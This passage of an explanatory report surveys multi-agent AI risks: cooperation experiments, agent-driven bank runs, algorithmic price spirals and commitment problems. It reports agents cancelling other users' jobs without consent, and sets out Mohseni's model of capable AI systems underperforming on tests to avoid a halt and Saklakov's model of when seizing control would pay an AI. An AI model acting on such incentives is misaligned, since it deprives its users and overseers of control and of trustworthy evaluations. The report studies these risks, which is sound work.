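The perfect signal is worth 0.693 units per round and the 90% signal is worth 0.368. The ratio of the best-informed agent's wealth to the second agent's should therefore grow by a factor of about 1.38 each round, or more than 400,000 over 40 rounds. In all five runs, the best-informed agent finished with at least 99.9% of the money. Agents with identical information should have stayed equal, but some did not, because one unlucky bet could permanently bankrupt an agent. Unlike a real market, this one had no new entrants or new money.

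### Cooperation under risk

Steady cooperation can come from habit rather than a response to danger. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in 3,950 games. In each game, six players started with 40 units and could pay 0, 2 or 4 into a shared fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund fell short of 120, everyone lost their remaining money with probability *p*. If all six paid an equal share of 20, each kept 20. If nobody paid, each could expect to keep 40(1 − *p*), so paying was better for the group only when *p* was above one half.

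Four of the five models paid about the same amount at every risk above zero. In an earlier experiment with people, half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%. Most of the models paid even when there was no risk and the money was wasted. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost stopped paying at zero risk when the instructions stated that only the player's own final payoff mattered. Several models could say correctly which choice had the higher expected payoff, but they didn't change how they played. Such habits can keep a group steady, but they also prevent it from adjusting when the danger changes.

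In a larger experiment, reported in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) placed about 600 agents in networks where each played a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with its neighbours. Two players who cooperated earned 7 each, but a player who defected against a cooperator earned 10 and left the cooperator with nothing. The average level of cooperation depended heavily on the model. With Llama 4, the closest match to people, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had in a human experiment. On a regular grid, cooperation rates varied less than half as much between agents as between people, but the agents' group average fluctuated more from round to round. Agents that react alike could produce both results, because their changes would add up instead of cancelling out.

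### Mixing different models

Simply mixing different models has not reliably stopped agents from acting alike. In the number-guessing game, mixed groups did worst, or tied for worst, when players learned the size of the error. Small mixed groups needed 13.8 rounds on average, compared with 11.3 for the worst single-model group, and medium and large mixed groups never reached the target. When players learned only the direction of the error, mixed groups did about as well as the others. The models reacted differently from one another but, unlike the human players, did not divide the work.

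A single agent running on a different model can also make a successful group fail. In the shared-fund game, six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target with exactly equal payments. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of them with Qwen3-235B, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually paid nothing in the last round. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents paid slightly more than they needed to, so they could cover the shortfall. Adding one Grok 4.20 agent, which overpaid heavily, enabled most groups of five Qwen agents to reach the target. The effect of mixing models therefore depended on whether the group had any surplus to cover a shortfall.

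Competition between models might make this worse, because the agent that pays least in a group keeps the most, whether or not the group succeeds. Huynh and colleagues simulated agents copying whichever model earned more. When the whole population was one group of six, Qwen tended to take over. The expected success rate in that setting, at a 90% risk, was 47%, compared with 76% if models were chosen at random. In larger populations whose members met in random groups, imitation favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk.

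Upgrading one member can have a similar effect. When Jiang and colleagues gave a stronger reasoning model to only one of the three upstream positions in the supply chain, that agent's costs fell but the whole chain's costs rose. Upgrading all four agents reduced order swings, and total cost was lowest when that upgrade was combined with shared information.

### Agents that serve different people

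These games do not show whether conflicting goals cause the trouble. An early simulation, GovSim (2024), tested whether language models could share a resource without exhausting it, but it scored payoffs in a game. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used more practical tasks in which people's requests compete for something scarce. In one arrangement each person had a separate agent, and in the other a single coordinator served everyone. Each person wanted the same things in both arrangements, so any difference came from dividing the work among agents.

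The teams did worse in all four settings. The table gives three of the results for Claude Opus 5, with agents that could send one another messages:

| Setting | Measure of success | Separate agents | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 30% | 64% |
| Programmers sharing machines that test code before a deadline | Share of the best achievable value | 81% | 92% |
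| Patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 71% | 84% |

In the fourth setting, groups arranged a shared meal, restaurant booking or trip. The coordinator honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as the teams did.

With the computing budget, many agents failed by doing nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to 16 agents. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models instead cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 agents never did this. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value, so a good group score can hide one agent's power over another agent's user.

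In the group bookings, the user's request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before reading it. The request was in the agent's working context in only 47 to 67% of cases. At the clinic, missing information mattered less for Opus 5. In 80% of the cases where facts about a patient arrived in several calls and the patient missed the deadline, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. More communication didn't always help. In the runs available for comparison, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without direct messages and 70% of the time with them, although agents in both groups could read shared patient notes.

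### Teams with one goal

Groups of agents can fail even when their members' goals don't conflict. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine copies of the same Claude model. In the team, one copy managed and divided the work, and the other eight each coded one part. One task was to design a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

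With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 1 point for the weaker Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models didn't always have larger gaps, though. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

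Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group leave a problem to one another. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they were more likely to ignore the problem or treat it as someone else's job. Across the models, single agents had a 24-point advantage, which fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours therefore explained 84% of the gap. This is a statistical association, and the model that labelled the behaviours was given each run's result, which could have biased its labels. In the news task, the same behaviours appeared but consistently explained the gap for only one model.

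### Goals, models or coordination

A lack of coordination explains these failures better than differences in goals or models do. Identical agents with a shared goal overcorrected in the number game and neglected safety in the software teams. In Paliskara and colleagues' tests, one coordinator handled the same competing requests better than separate agents did. Mixing different models made some groups perform worse, but groups using a single model also failed often.

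The most reliable remedies gave one agent authority over the others' work instead of only letting the agents talk. In Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best fix was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. In the experiment with a shared computing budget, adding an agent to direct the others improved results at every team size. When told to rank jobs by value, this agent outperformed the single coordinator in groups of four and eight users.

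Agents didn't always need a leader. In the programming task, telling Opus 5 agents the release manager's priorities worked about as well as adding a leader. In the group bookings, limiting checkout to a leader had almost no effect. But when a technical check forced agents to read their messages before ordering, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% from rerunning them alone. At the clinic, three clearer instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%. These fixes all settle who acts or what an agent must do before it acts.

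This conclusion is limited to mild conflicts. Paliskara and colleagues chose requests that allowed useful compromises, and none of these experiments increased the conflict between goals while holding everything else constant. Paliskara and colleagues also cite research by Anthropic from August 2026 in which agents with incompatible goals readily escalated into a turf war. Agents that share a goal can be dangerous too, as were those that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Rival firms and governments may also refuse to accept a common leader, and the experiments give little evidence about how their agents would behave without one.

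## How fast movement of money and other resources can enlarge a shock

In most of the experiments above, a group that overreacted lost points or time and could start again, but participants in real markets can't always do so. For example, a bank that would otherwise have survived can fail because its customers withdraw their money quickly. AI agents could make such bank runs larger and faster.

### From one withdrawal to a bank run

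A bank lends out most of the money its customers deposit and keeps a small part as cash. Suppose a bank has 100 in deposits and 20 in cash. If customers withdraw 1 every hour, the cash lasts 20 hours. If they withdraw 1 every minute, it lasts 20 minutes. The bank can borrow another 30 from the central bank, but arranging the loan takes five hours. In the slow case, the bank still has 15 in cash when the loan arrives. In the fast case, the bank runs out of cash 4 hours and 40 minutes before the loan arrives.

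Even when people move the money themselves, a bank run can be fast by historical standards. According to Bloomberg's *Banks Must Prepare for a High-Speed Run on Deposits* (2026), Silicon Valley Bank lost a quarter of its deposits in one day in 2023, an average of about 1% of the original total per hour. Its customers used phones, banking apps and social media.

Agents could speed up each stage of a bank run. Agents that watch the same signals, such as a bank's share price, learn of trouble at the same moment. If moving money takes almost no effort, even a small worry justifies it, so agents withdraw many customers' money at once. Agents that ignored the original news then respond to the withdrawals.

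How much a shock grows depends on how strongly agents respond to one another. Suppose each unit withdrawn leads to *r* more units in the next wave. If *r* is below 1, a first withdrawal of *x* grows to a total of

*x*/(1 − *r*).

A first withdrawal of 1 leads to total withdrawals of 2 if *r* is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 25 if it is 0.96. The bank's 20 in cash covers the first two totals but not the third. Cheaper switching raises *r*, while faster agents shorten the time between waves. If *r* is 0.96, the cash runs out in the 40th wave, 39 hours after the first if waves are an hour apart and 39 minutes after if they are a minute apart. Speed doesn't change the total in this simple model, but it gives the bank and its regulators less time to interrupt the run.

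Joining a run can be sensible for each customer. If the bank had to sell its remaining 80 in loans in a hurry, it might get only 60 for them. Together with its cash, that would cover 80 of the 100 it owes, so the last customers to leave would lose everything. No customer gains by acting differently from all the others, so everyone staying and everyone leaving are both Nash equilibria, as in Diamond and Dybvig's standard model of bank runs. An agent that faithfully protects its owner's savings can therefore help to destroy a bank that would otherwise have repaid everyone.

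### Why banks need customers who stay

Hyper-switching is the rapid, repeated movement of customers between suppliers through automated assistants. In *Digital Market Perfection*, the legal scholar Van Loo (2019) discussed assistants that would transfer bank accounts, take out cable subscriptions and buy groceries. He expected large benefits for consumers, but argued that earlier research had missed drawbacks for the wider economy, including the risk that a firm could suddenly lose its customers. Conglomerates are partly protected because they can survive an exodus from one of their businesses. Easier switching should therefore help small competitors, but it could also give firms a reason to become larger.

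Van Loo also found that the agencies overseeing automated assistants dealt with consumer protection and competition, while the agencies responsible for the wider economy had no authority over the assistants.

Banks are especially exposed to hyper-switching because part of their value exists only while customers stay. *Deposit Franchise Runs* (Drechsler, Savov and colleagues, 2023) studies this part, called the deposit franchise, which comes from paying depositors less than the market rate. Suppose a bank pays 1% on 100 in deposits, spends another 1% on running the accounts and could earn 4% on safe investments. It makes 2 a year from the deposits, and that income is worth about 16 today if the customers stay for ten years.

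Suppose also that the bank holds bonds that lost value when interest rates rose and would now sell for 90. With its customers, the bank is worth 106 and owes 100. If they all leave, it has only 90 and can't repay everyone, even if it sells the bonds instantly at full market price. A deposit franchise run can therefore happen at a bank whose assets are all easy to sell, whereas a Diamond–Dybvig run requires loans that are hard to sell.

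In this model, uninsured depositors start the run. A run is more likely when interest rates are high, because the bank then has a more valuable deposit franchise to lose. A bank could protect itself by holding shorter-term bonds, but it might then become insolvent if rates fell. Drechsler and colleagues conclude that avoiding both dangers requires enough capital to cover the possible loss of the uninsured part of the franchise.

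Agents could reduce the value of this franchise without any panic, by looking for higher interest. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that customers keep about $1.6 trillion in accounts that earn nothing at the US banks JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. It suggests that agents could move household cash from accounts paying 0.1% to accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, that would raise yearly interest from $10 to between $330 and $500. Paying 3.3% on the whole $1.6 trillion would cost the three banks about $53 billion a year, although customers need to keep some of that money available for payments.

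Such agents could affect banks even if only a minority of customers used them. The consultancy McKinsey's *The end of inertia* estimates that if 10 to 20% of European consumers let agents move their cash, banks' net interest margins could fall by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. This is a projection, and no one has yet observed an effect of that size. If it is roughly right, agents seeking only better interest would leave banks with less protection in a panic.

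### How likely an agent-driven run is

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, discussed this possibility in a speech on 16 November 2026, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026). EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports his warning that AI agents might detect signs of strain or differences in interest rates and move deposits automatically, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. Major banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without authorisation the banks could verify. Barr proposed consent checks and technical limits on agents.

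Barr was describing a scenario that hasn't happened. Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026) points out that he gave no figure for how often agents had tried to enter accounts, and that an attempt isn't the same as a completed transfer. US congressman Bill Foster went further, telling regulators that with agents Silicon Valley Bank could have failed in seconds instead of hours, Banking Dive reported. That would require payment systems to process a large share of a bank's deposits almost instantly. The model in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) limits how many withdrawals a bank can process, and such a limit would slow even the fastest agents.

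Experts interviewed by the trade newspaper *American Banker* considered such runs possible but unlikely. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, writes that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia will keep an agent from sweeping up all consumers' deposits any time soon.

Good evidence shows that depositors rarely switch banks, even when switching is easy. The economists Frenkel and Segev studied a digital reform in Israel that greatly reduced the time and effort needed to change banks. The share of customers who switched each year rose only from 0.6% to about 1.4%. However, those customers still had to notice a better offer and decide to act on it. An AI agent with a standing instruction does both, so its owner has to act only once, when giving the instruction. The Israeli result is therefore a better guide to how slowly people will adopt such agents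 than to how quickly deposits will move once they have.

Agents could also make runs less likely. The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) expects AI tools to move deposits according to criteria that customers set, such as interest, a bank's apparent safety or diversification. Deposit insurance in the United States generally covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. An agent told to diversify could keep $1 million fully insured by spreading it across four banks, which would remove the main reason to run. According to the paper, runs could still become significantly more frequent.

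For now, a run by companies seems more likely than one by households. Large companies hold balances far above the insurance limit, and many already use software to manage their cash.

### The $23 million book

Prices can also spiral when algorithms respond to one another. In April 2011, two Amazon sellers were using algorithms to price *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook. Baronchelli recounts that the biologist Michael Eisen watched the price climb until one copy was listed at $23,698,655.93.

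Eisen worked out both rules and described them on his blog. The first seller charged 0.9983 times the second seller's price, to be slightly cheaper. The second charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Eisen guessed that the second seller didn't own the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy if anyone ordered it, so it needed a higher price to make a profit.

Each rule was reasonable alone, but together they multiplied the price in every round by

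0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

The price therefore rose by about 27% per round. The sellers updated their prices about once a day, so the price grew almost elevenfold in ten days. At one round a minute, the same growth would have taken ten minutes. If the second seller had added only 0.1%, each round would have multiplied the price by 0.9993, and the price would have fallen slowly.

Neither algorithm checked whether anyone would pay the price. Prices stopped rising when the first seller cut its price to $106.23, and the second seller's algorithm then lowered that seller's price to $134.97. The episode did little harm because nobody had to buy the book.

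### The Flash Crash

A similar feedback loop affected a real-money market on 6 May 2010. A joint staff report from two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traces part of that day's crash to one investment firm. The firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

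Heavy trading usually means there are many buyers, so the rule made sense in normal conditions. That afternoon, high-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume without adding many lasting buyers, and the program responded by selling faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken the firm more than five hours.

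The price of the contracts fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. The exchange then automatically paused trading in them for five seconds, after which their price stabilised and began to recover. Prices of many individual shares kept falling for longer, but Baronchelli notes that US markets had largely recovered within about half an hour.

Both episodes involved simple programs with fixed rules. A modern AI agent would probably recognise that a used textbook isn't worth $23 million. It might find a false signal harder to recognise in a falling market, where a low price could mean that other agents have overreacted or that they have information it lacks.

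### Similar models with different goals

Having many agents in a market gives little protection if they all make the same judgement. Suppose the bank in the earlier example has 1,000 depositors with equal balances and enough cash to repay 200 of them. An ambiguous news report appears, and each depositor's agent has a 5% chance of deciding to withdraw. If the agents decide independently, about 50 withdraw, with a standard deviation of about 7, and the bank survives. If they are copies of one model that all read the report in the same way, there is a 95% chance that none withdraw and a 5% chance that all do. The average number of withdrawals is still 50, but the bank now has a 5% chance of failing.

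Partial similarity matters too. The standard deviation, which measures the typical variation in the number of departures, is

√(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)),

where *n* is the number of agents, *p* is each agent's chance of leaving and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' decisions. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the variation in this example from 7 customers to 69.

Agents whose owners have different goals can still all withdraw their money at once, because those goals affect how the agents respond to a forecast but not the forecast itself. Suppose a cautious saver's agent withdraws when it estimates a 1% chance that the bank will fail, a company's agent at 3% and a speculator's at 8%. If the estimate rises to 2%, only the saver's agent withdraws. If all three agents use the same model and it wrongly estimates 10%, they all withdraw. Different goals therefore protect the bank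 from small scares but not from a large shared mistake. Using models that make different mistakes would help more, because some agents would still consider the bank safe.

Barr raised the same concern about traders who use a few AI models trained on overlapping data. According to EconoTimes, he warned that a shared flaw or manipulated inputs could disrupt markets more broadly. He added that traders weren't yet widely using generative AI to trade autonomously, so the concern is mainly about the future.

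Using models from different companies may not be enough to prevent shared mistakes. Baronchelli cites a 2025 study, *Artificial Hivemind*, which found that different language models often give similar answers. The card-game experiment discussed earlier found that changing models would remove only part of the overlap in mistakes. Neither study tested decisions about money.

### When fast movement steadies a market

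Moving money quickly steadies a market when each move reduces the incentive to make another. Suppose the same share sells for 100 on one exchange and 97 on another. Agents will buy it at 97 and sell it at 100, which raises the lower price and lowers the higher one until the gap is too small to profit from. Faster agents close the gap sooner, so fewer people trade at a wrong price.

The same agents could steady or destabilise a bank, depending on why they withdraw their money. If they leave because it pays too little interest, it can raise its rate to give them less reason to leave. But if they fear the bank will fail, each withdrawal makes failure more likely and strengthens the reason for leaving. The first case can also lead to the second, because a bank that loses many customers to better rates may begin to look unsafe.

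Even helpful corrections can overshoot if too many agents make them at once, as happened in the models of group learning. Markets are steadier when some participants want to trade in the opposite direction from the rest and have time to do so. The Flash Crash ended partly because other investors judged that prices had fallen too far. If every agent had relied on the same mistaken estimate of value, fewer would have bought.

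The crowding in Ezaki and colleagues' server experiment delayed jobs, but it couldn't cause a run, because server users, unlike bank depositors, aren't owed anything they can withdraw. A company that had borrowed heavily to build data centres could still get into trouble if its customers left suddenly, and any damage would then spread through its debts.

### How harm spreads between sectors

A shock that begins outside finance can also cause a bank run. PYMNTS's *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack* describes how a cyberattack could make customers think their money was unsafe. A person might call the bank or wait for confirmation, but an agent programmed to respond to risk alerts might move the money immediately. These withdrawals could leave the bank short of cash even if the attackers had stolen little.

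The philosopher Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes a broader argument of this kind. A polycrisis is a set of harms that make one another worse. Bales divides the argument into three claims:

- AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and lower wages.
- These harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
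- The combined damage will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Suppose a cyberattack alone would cost a country 5 units and a bank run alone would cost it 10. If the attack sets off the run while the bank's payment systems are down, the bank can't reassure its customers or arrange a loan, and companies can't pay their staff. The total might then be 40 instead of 15. An analyst who studied each danger separately would miss the extra 25, which comes from their interaction.

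Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world, so his argument applies to a multipolar one. He also assumes that AI agents don't have limitless goals and that society changes slowly enough for people to respond, at least with the help of AI tools. Society could change that slowly over the years even if some events, such as a 20-minute run, were too fast for anyone to stop.

AI could also lower wages and raise unemployment by replacing workers. This would happen more slowly than a run on deposits, since an employer can't usually replace its staff in minutes. But workers who had lost their income would have less in savings to fall back on if their bank then failed.

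The bank example supports only the second of the three claims. It shows how one harm can set off another, but not that the result would be an existential catastrophe. Bales argues only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, and he deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong. Connections between sectors can also limit harm. For example, a central bank can lend to a bank that is under attack, and AI systems can find software flaws before attackers do. Whether an initial shock grows depends partly on whether this help arrives before the agents have moved the money.

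## When power shifts too quickly for agreements to hold

No higher authority enforces agreements between rival states, and none would enforce agreements between AI systems that no government could overrule. Such agreements can fail because of a commitment problem, in which a party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms later. Its rival may then prefer to fight now, even though fighting leaves both worse off. Researchers developed this idea to explain wars between states, but it applies to any destructive use of force, including sabotaging a data centre or permanently shutting down an AI system.

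### Why a declining side may fight

War is hard to explain if both sides are rational, because it destroys things they could have divided. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main explanations. Each side may bluff about its strength or resolve, so neither knows what the other would accept. The sides may also be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, which can cause war even when they understand each other's strength and aims perfectly.

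Suppose two rivals divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year, and the winner of a war takes both. The declining side would win a war with probability *p*₁ this year and *p*₂ next year. If it fights now, it can expect 2*p*₁. If it waits, the rising side can give it at most the whole of this year's prize. Next year it will receive only what it could enforce by threatening to fight, which is *p*₂. It therefore fights now if

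2*p*₁ − *p*₂ > 1.

If *p*₁ is 0.8, fighting is worth 1.6 to the declining side. If *p*₂ is 0.7, waiting is worth up to 1.7, so it keeps the peace. If *p*₂ is 0.3, waiting is worth at most 1.3, so it fights.

Now suppose a war this year would also reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. The declining side can expect 1.5 from fighting and the rising side 0.3, so both would prefer a deal that gave them 1.6 and 0.4. But that deal requires the rising side to hand over 0.6 next year, when it could safely hand over only 0.3. The declining side knows this, so it still fights.

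Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't fear a future attack. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia could have promised not to press too hard in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had good reason to do so anyway. Fearon claims only that this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself.

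The rising side can sometimes prevent a war by limiting its own strength. In the example without war costs, it could give its rival enough weapons or territory to keep *p*₂ at 0.6, and the rival would no longer gain by fighting. European powers had a similar custom called compensation, under which a state that gained territory was expected to let the others gain some too.

### How large a shift is too large

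The example assumes that both sides know the odds, care only about their average winnings and value the two years equally. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a more general result from four assumptions:

- The parties cannot bind themselves to future divisions.
- Each can use force to secure an expected share of what they are dividing.
- Using force destroys some of it.
- The balance of power changes over time.

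Bargaining then breaks down if

increase in what the rising side could secure by force > bargaining surplus,

where the surplus is the total value minus what each side could secure by force now. In the example with war costs, the rising side could secure 0.3 this year and, if a later war cost nothing, 0.7 next year. That is an increase of 0.4. The surplus is 2 − 1.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the peace fails.

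For patient rivals with a long future ahead of them, the condition becomes

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*,

where Δ is the fall in the declining side's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of the total value that war would destroy. If war would destroy 20%, a fall of more than 25 percentage points in one period leads to war. A sudden fall of 50 points would therefore cause a war, while five separate falls of 10 points would not meet the condition.

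Rapid AI progress could make agreements harder to keep than slow progress of the same size, because power would shift further before the parties could change their terms. AI agents that renegotiated every hour could break a large shift into many small ones, which would help to keep the peace. They could not do this if one new model changed the balance of power all at once.

### Human authorities and AI systems

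According to Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), Goldstein argues in *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2026) that failures of both information and commitment are unusually likely between humans and AI. An AI system's abilities could grow much faster than an army or an economy, and humans may not know how capable it has become. Fearon's reasoning applies only if the system acts as though it has goals of its own and could resist human control, because a system that its developer can retrain or switch off at will has nothing to bargain with.

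Mohseni shows how a commitment problem could lead humans to halt a transition to more capable AI that both sides could gain from. Suppose humans and today's AI systems each receive 5 from working together. More capable systems would produce 20 in total, and a split of 8 for humans and 12 for the AI would be better for both. But by then the AI would need humans less and could offer them only 3. Humans who expect this would halt the transition and keep their 5. If the AI could bind itself today to giving humans 8 later, they would let the transition continue.

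More alignment can make a halt more likely. One of Mohseni's computed examples varied how independent later AI systems were from humans and how much bargaining power they had. When the AI gave no weight to human welfare, humans made a mutually harmful halt in 65% of the combinations. This rose to 86% at an alignment of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, then fell to 43% at 0.99 and zero at 0.998. A moderately aligned AI gives humans a better deal at first, so they have more to lose later. These percentages depend on the range of cases Mohseni chose and are not estimates of how likely a halt is.

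Humans must also know when to halt. If they would stop any system that they knew to be highly capable, such a system has a reason to perform badly on tests. Mohseni finds that it will hide its ability if

cost of hiding < (1 − η)*V*,

where η is the chance that evaluators detect the deception and *V* is the value to the system of being allowed to continue. If *V* is 100 and evaluators catch 40% of attempts, the system hides its ability whenever doing so costs less than 60. This applies to aligned and misaligned systems alike, so hiding is not proof of bad intentions. The result assumes that highly capable systems are rare enough for humans to keep trusting a low score. Mohseni recommends that humans not base the decision to halt on capability alone.

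### When a takeover would pay

The same conflict looks different from the AI system's side. In Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), a system earns a reward *r* in each period it runs, and humans shut it down with probability *p* per period. It can end this risk by seizing control at a one-time cost *C*. Its patience γ is the value it places today on one unit of reward in the next period. The confrontation incentive is the value of seizing control minus the value of cooperating:

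Δ = (γ*r*/(1 − γ) − *C*) − *r*/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

(This Δ is unrelated to Powell's.) Suppose *r* is 1, γ is 0.99 and the shutdown risk is 1% per period. Seizing control is worth 99 − *C* and cooperating is worth 50.25, so a system gains from a takeover if *C* is below 48.75. If humans cut the shutdown risk to 0.1%, cooperating would be worth about 91 and the system would gain from a takeover only if *C* were below about 8. But humans have a commitment problem too, because a system may not believe their promise to leave it running.

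Saklakov concludes that stable peace is impossible if Δ is zero or higher, because humans who know this will shut the system down first. This conclusion assumes that every takeover succeeds. If a failed attempt left the system with nothing and *C* were 1, the system in the example would need a success rate of about 52% before an attempt was worthwhile. The system in the model can also only cooperate or fight, so the model can't show whether the two sides could agree on something in between. An aligned system never fights in the model because the model assigns it an extremely high cost of fighting.

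### AI systems with one another

In extending the argument to several AI systems, Saklakov only conjectures that a single system with a non-negative confrontation incentive could destabilise the whole group and draw the others into a conflict. The assumption that a takeover would certainly succeed is even less realistic with several systems, because the others could resist or retaliate.

Most AI agents would not face a serious commitment problem where courts work. If one company's agent promises another company a share of next year's profits, a court can enforce the promise. The problem remains when no court has power over both sides, as with agents working for hostile governments, or when an agent could do irreversible damage before a court could act.

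Bargaining over computing power could be especially difficult because whoever gains it will have more power in later bargaining. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more. An agent that gave a rival some of its chips would have reason to fear the same. Powell shows that war results only if a small concession causes a large jump in power. If war would destroy 20% of the value at stake, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points. Chips are easier to divide than a mountain pass, so gradual transfers might keep the peace, unless one more batch would let the rival train a much stronger model.

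An advantage in striking first creates another danger. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each like best to shoot the other in the back. No peaceful division can hold if

*p*_f − *p*_s > *c*_A + *c*_B,

where *p*_f is A's chance of winning if it attacks first, *p*_s is its chance if B does, and the costs of war to A and B are fractions of the prize. If A wins 70% of the time when it attacks and 40% when it defends, the combined costs must be at least 30% of the prize to keep the peace. Powell traces this danger to the same mechanism as before, because a party that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first.

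Computer attacks could create such an advantage, since an attacker that disabled its rival's systems might face no response. Fearon doubts that this advantage often causes wars by itself. He thinks it mainly shrinks the range of possible deals, which makes other disputes harder to settle.

### States racing to build AI

These assumptions fit states best because Fearon and Powell built their models for states. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. The essay treats commitment problems as the more important cause. A state about to gain overwhelming power could promise to respect its rivals' independence, but nothing would make it keep the promise.

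Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to prevent this by threatening sabotage. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project. Rivals could begin with spying, then covertly damage training runs, launch open cyberattacks on data centres and, as a last resort, bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this is already the default situation because data centres are hard to protect. Building them underground could take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers could still get in.

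In the commitment problem, a declining state has a reason to act early, and sabotage that takes few resources makes this easier. The rising state may therefore limit its own progress to avoid an attack. This works only if rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one and the attacked state does not mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clarifying the likely steps of escalation in advance, building data centres far from cities, using AI systems to inspect projects without revealing the projects' secrets, and giving several states joint control of off-switches.

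The computer worm Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, shows that covert sabotage is possible. It is weaker evidence that sabotage deters, because Iran continued its nuclear programme. A state might also make software improvements to its AI that rivals can't see from outside.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, treat the threat of attack as a reason not to race to build superintelligence. If it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have good reason to attack the project before it is finished. Strict secrecy could make an attack more likely, while weak secrecy would let rivals steal the research and keep up. Even a state that avoided war might lose control of the AI, particularly if it had rushed. If it kept control, the few people in charge could use the AI to dominate their own country.

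Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. In their illustration, both states get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their explanation.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, that chance would have to exceed 50%. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

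The disagreement therefore depends on how good winning would be. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a state that estimates a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that its rival will build one if it holds back. If it considers those outcomes equally bad, it will race. Reliable checks on the rival's work could lower that 20% chance.

### Promises built into chips

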